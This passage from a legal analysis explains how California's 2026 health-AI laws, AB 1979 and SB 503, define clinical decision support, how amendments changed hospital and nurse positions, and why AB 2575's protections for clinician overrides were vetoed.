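Whether the law covers the alert depends on what triggers it. A simple look-up of two drugs may have counted as "data analytics" in April, but the final law probably excludes it because a look-up infers little, if anything. If a learned model triggers the same alert, the law covers it. Simple scores whose points statisticians derived from patient records also became harder to classify, because the final definition no longer mentions statistical modelling.

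The discharge summary is harder to classify. In April, it was enough that the next doctor would use it to plan care. Since July, the software has had to produce one of the five listed outputs. A plain account of a hospital stay may not be one of them, but a draft that suggests a follow-up scan contains a recommendation.

Two exceptions leave the matter unsettled. The exclusion for patient education might cover a summary's instructions for care at home, but only if giving such advice doesn't require a licence, and the March version treated giving it as professional work. The law also exempts documentation that involves no professional judgment, but only when an "automated decision system" produces it. Such a system is defined by its simplified output, which hardly describes two pages of prose. In August, legislators removed "automated decision system" from the definition of decision support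 but left it in the exemption, so the exemption may not protect the scribes it seems intended to cover.

### Which objections the amendments met

The California Hospital Association eventually stopped opposing the bill. Its bill tracker, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026), gives its final position as neutral. Legislative analysts listed the association as an opponent on 1 July but not on 13 August, so the July amendments probably changed its position, perhaps together with a promise of further amendments.

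Those amendments fully met the objection to "ensure", since a hospital now only has to take reasonable steps. Deleting the sole-basis rule also removed the source of the supposed conflict over shared records. The final law makes the distinction the association had said was missing, between AI that informs clinicians and AI that acts alone. It attaches a duty to the first and bans the second.

California only partly met the association's objection that the definition was too broad. The definition still covers two of the association's four examples, deterioration scores and AI-generated medication recommendations, and may cover the other two. The association accepted it once the duty attached to it became lighter, as Colorado's hospitals did with theirs.

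Most other opponents also dropped out. Analysts listed 28 organisations against the bill on 1 July and nine by 13 August. Assembly votes for the bill rose from 48 in May to 66 for the final version. Scripps Health, a San Diego hospital system, stayed opposed, as did Epic. AdvaMed, the device makers' association, complained that the new definition was much broader than the industry's own and could include glucose monitors, heart monitors and pathology tools that the FDA already regulates. AdvaMed was right about the scope, because California's law, unlike Colorado's, has no exemption for FDA-regulated devices, but the duty falls on the hospitals that use the devices, not on the manufacturers.

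The nurses gave up more than the hospitals did. Under the final law, a hospital complies even if a doctor signs a pre-filled sepsis order without reading it, as long as the hospital took reasonable steps to leave her free to refuse. That is much closer to the human-in-the-loop model the nurses had rejected than to a human in command. They did win the ban on AI performing licensed functions independently, which applies to any tool that includes AI, even if it doesn't count as decision support.

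Some legislators may not have noticed how much the bill had changed. The analysis for the Senate's final vote in August quoted comments on two provisions that legislators had deleted seven weeks earlier. The nurses' association said that a professional must "independently review and approve" clinical decisions, and Scripps Health objected to the sole-basis rule.

### The bill that would have protected overrides

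The nurses' association also backed AB 2575, by Assembly Member Liz Ortega, which dealt with what happens when a clinician disagrees with the software. By July the bill had three main parts:

- **Disclosure.** Hospitals would have to tell staff how a decision support system was developed and how it works, 90 days before deploying it and again whenever they took on new employees.
- **Protection for staff.** Employers could not punish a worker based solely on her decision to override a system's output or to rely on it.
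- **Liability.** A developer or hospital facing a lawsuit could not argue that a clinician's failure to override the output was a superseding cause, which would end its own liability.

The California State Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) adds that the disclosure had to include a notice telling direct care staff that they may override the system when they judge that the patient needs it.

The California Hospital Association said it shared the bill's goals but fought it to the end. In its July campaign document, the association argued that the disclosures would create a lot of work and little useful information, partly because some of the required data don't apply to older systems. In *AI Isn't the Boogeyman*, its chief executive claimed that the disclosure rules would effectively ban some documentation tools. Neither document includes a cost estimate. The 90-day notice was a more concrete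 problem, since a hospital that needed a tool for only six months would have had to plan for it three months ahead.

The association found the protection for staff more troubling. It warned that hospitals could not take corrective action when a clinician wrongly overrode an accurate alert and a patient came to harm. The word "solely" would have limited that protection. If a nurse dismissed a sepsis alert and also failed to check on the patient, the hospital could have disciplined her for the missed check. But if dismissing the alert was her only mistake, the bill might have protected her. Hospitals need some way to respond to a dangerous pattern of overrides, and legislators could have allowed retraining while banning punishment.

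The same clause protected workers who followed the software, a group the association doesn't discuss in its document. If a nurse trusted a low score, as her hospital had trained her to, and the score was wrong, she would have had a defence against dismissal.

The liability clause would have kept developers and hospitals in a lawsuit, but it did not absolve the clinician. A jury could presumably still have assigned her a share of the fault.

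Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September, the same day he signed AB 1979. He had objected to notice requirements before. In 2025 he vetoed SB 7, a bill on software that employers use to make decisions about workers, because it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even for "the most innocuous tools". That message doesn't establish why he vetoed AB 2575. An objection to paperwork would apply only to the bill's disclosures, since its other two parts required no new documents.

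As a result, California has no statute that expressly protects a nurse who overrides AI. AB 858, an earlier bill to let hospital workers override new health technology without retaliation, passed in 2022, but Newsom vetoed it at the request of its author and sponsor. Developers can still argue in California courts that a clinician's failure to override a product ended the developer's liability.

### One definition, two laws

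SB 503, by Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, did become law, and it uses the same definition of decision support as AB 1979. Reed Smith explains that the law addresses bias by requiring hospitals and developers to make reasonable efforts to identify systems that could foreseeably worsen access, quality or outcomes for people with protected characteristics such as race or sex. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the harm.

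The shared definition spares hospitals some work, because they can use one list of tools for both laws. In April, legislative analysts were still describing SB 503 as a bill on "patient care decision support tools", the term in the federal civil-rights rule. If the bill had kept that term, hospitals might have needed a separate list for each law.

SB 503 also gives hospitals information that many of them lack. Developers must state each system's intended uses and risks. They must also supply documents that summarise the training data, explain how they evaluated the system's performance and limitations, and recommend how to monitor it. Reed Smith expects hospitals to welcome the information, because developers are generally unwilling to provide it. The timing is fortunate too, because the federal requirement for model cards ends on 28 December 2026, four days before California's law takes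 effect.

The documents are a partial substitute at best, because they concentrate on bias and SB 503 requires disclosure only to the organisation that deploys the software. AB 2575 would have made hospitals pass information on to the staff who use it.

Newsom vetoed a fourth bill, SB 903, by Senator Steve Padilla. It would have allowed only licensed professionals to provide psychotherapy, including therapy delivered through AI, and would have limited their use of AI to administrative and supplementary support. Illinois has a similar law.

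AB 1979 partly overlaps with this, since it bars a licensed clinic from letting a chatbot independently conduct therapy that requires a licence. But this restriction applies only to health facilities, clinics and physicians' practices, so it may not cover a psychologist in private practice or a company that sells a therapy app directly to the public. AB 1979 separately requires businesses that offer consumer chatbots for managing health information or a medical condition to follow the state's medical privacy law.

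### What hospitals must do from 1 January 2027

Both new laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither expressly requires hospitals to list their AI tools, but it is hard to see how they could comply without doing so. For each tool that counts as decision support, a hospital must take reasonable steps to keep its clinicians free to use their own judgment and to guard against bias. It must also check that none of its AI performs licensed work independently or directs unlicensed staff in doing it. There is an exception for supervised trainees.

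The law doesn't define "reasonable steps". A hospital that forbids the on-call doctor to cancel the antibiotic in the pre-filled sepsis order without waking a consultant has arguably taken away her ability to exercise independent judgment, and should probably change its policy. It is less clear whether she keeps that ability when she has 32 outputs to review and time to check only ten. A court could decide that reasonable steps include adequate staffing, or that an override button is enough.

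The law might also give some of the protection that the governor vetoed. A nurse whose manager punished her for overriding a score could argue that the hospital had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve her judgment. But she would be relying on an inference, whereas AB 2575 would have given her an explicit right.

"Independently" is also undefined, and the consequences could be larger. A hospital that used UpDoc's insulin agent would say that the physician who set its limits made the decision, but a critic could reply that no licensed person chose that day's dose. The diabetic eye test may raise a similar problem, because AB 1979 has no exception for devices the FDA has authorised to work without a clinician. If the law requires a licence to interpret the image, a California clinic that uses the test as intended could be breaking state law.

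It is also unclear who would enforce the main duty against a hospital. The final law gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who violate it, which mostly means doctors who run their own practices. Licensing boards can seek an injunction against a hospital if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The law specifies no penalty for a hospital that only fails to protect its clinicians' judgment.

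Someone might still sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful business practice. Private plaintiffs can ask a judge to stop the practice and order the return of money gained from it, but they can't recover damages for an injury. Most of the state's licensing boards expect AB 1979 to lead to more complaints, but they could not estimate how many because nobody has data on how often such violations occur.
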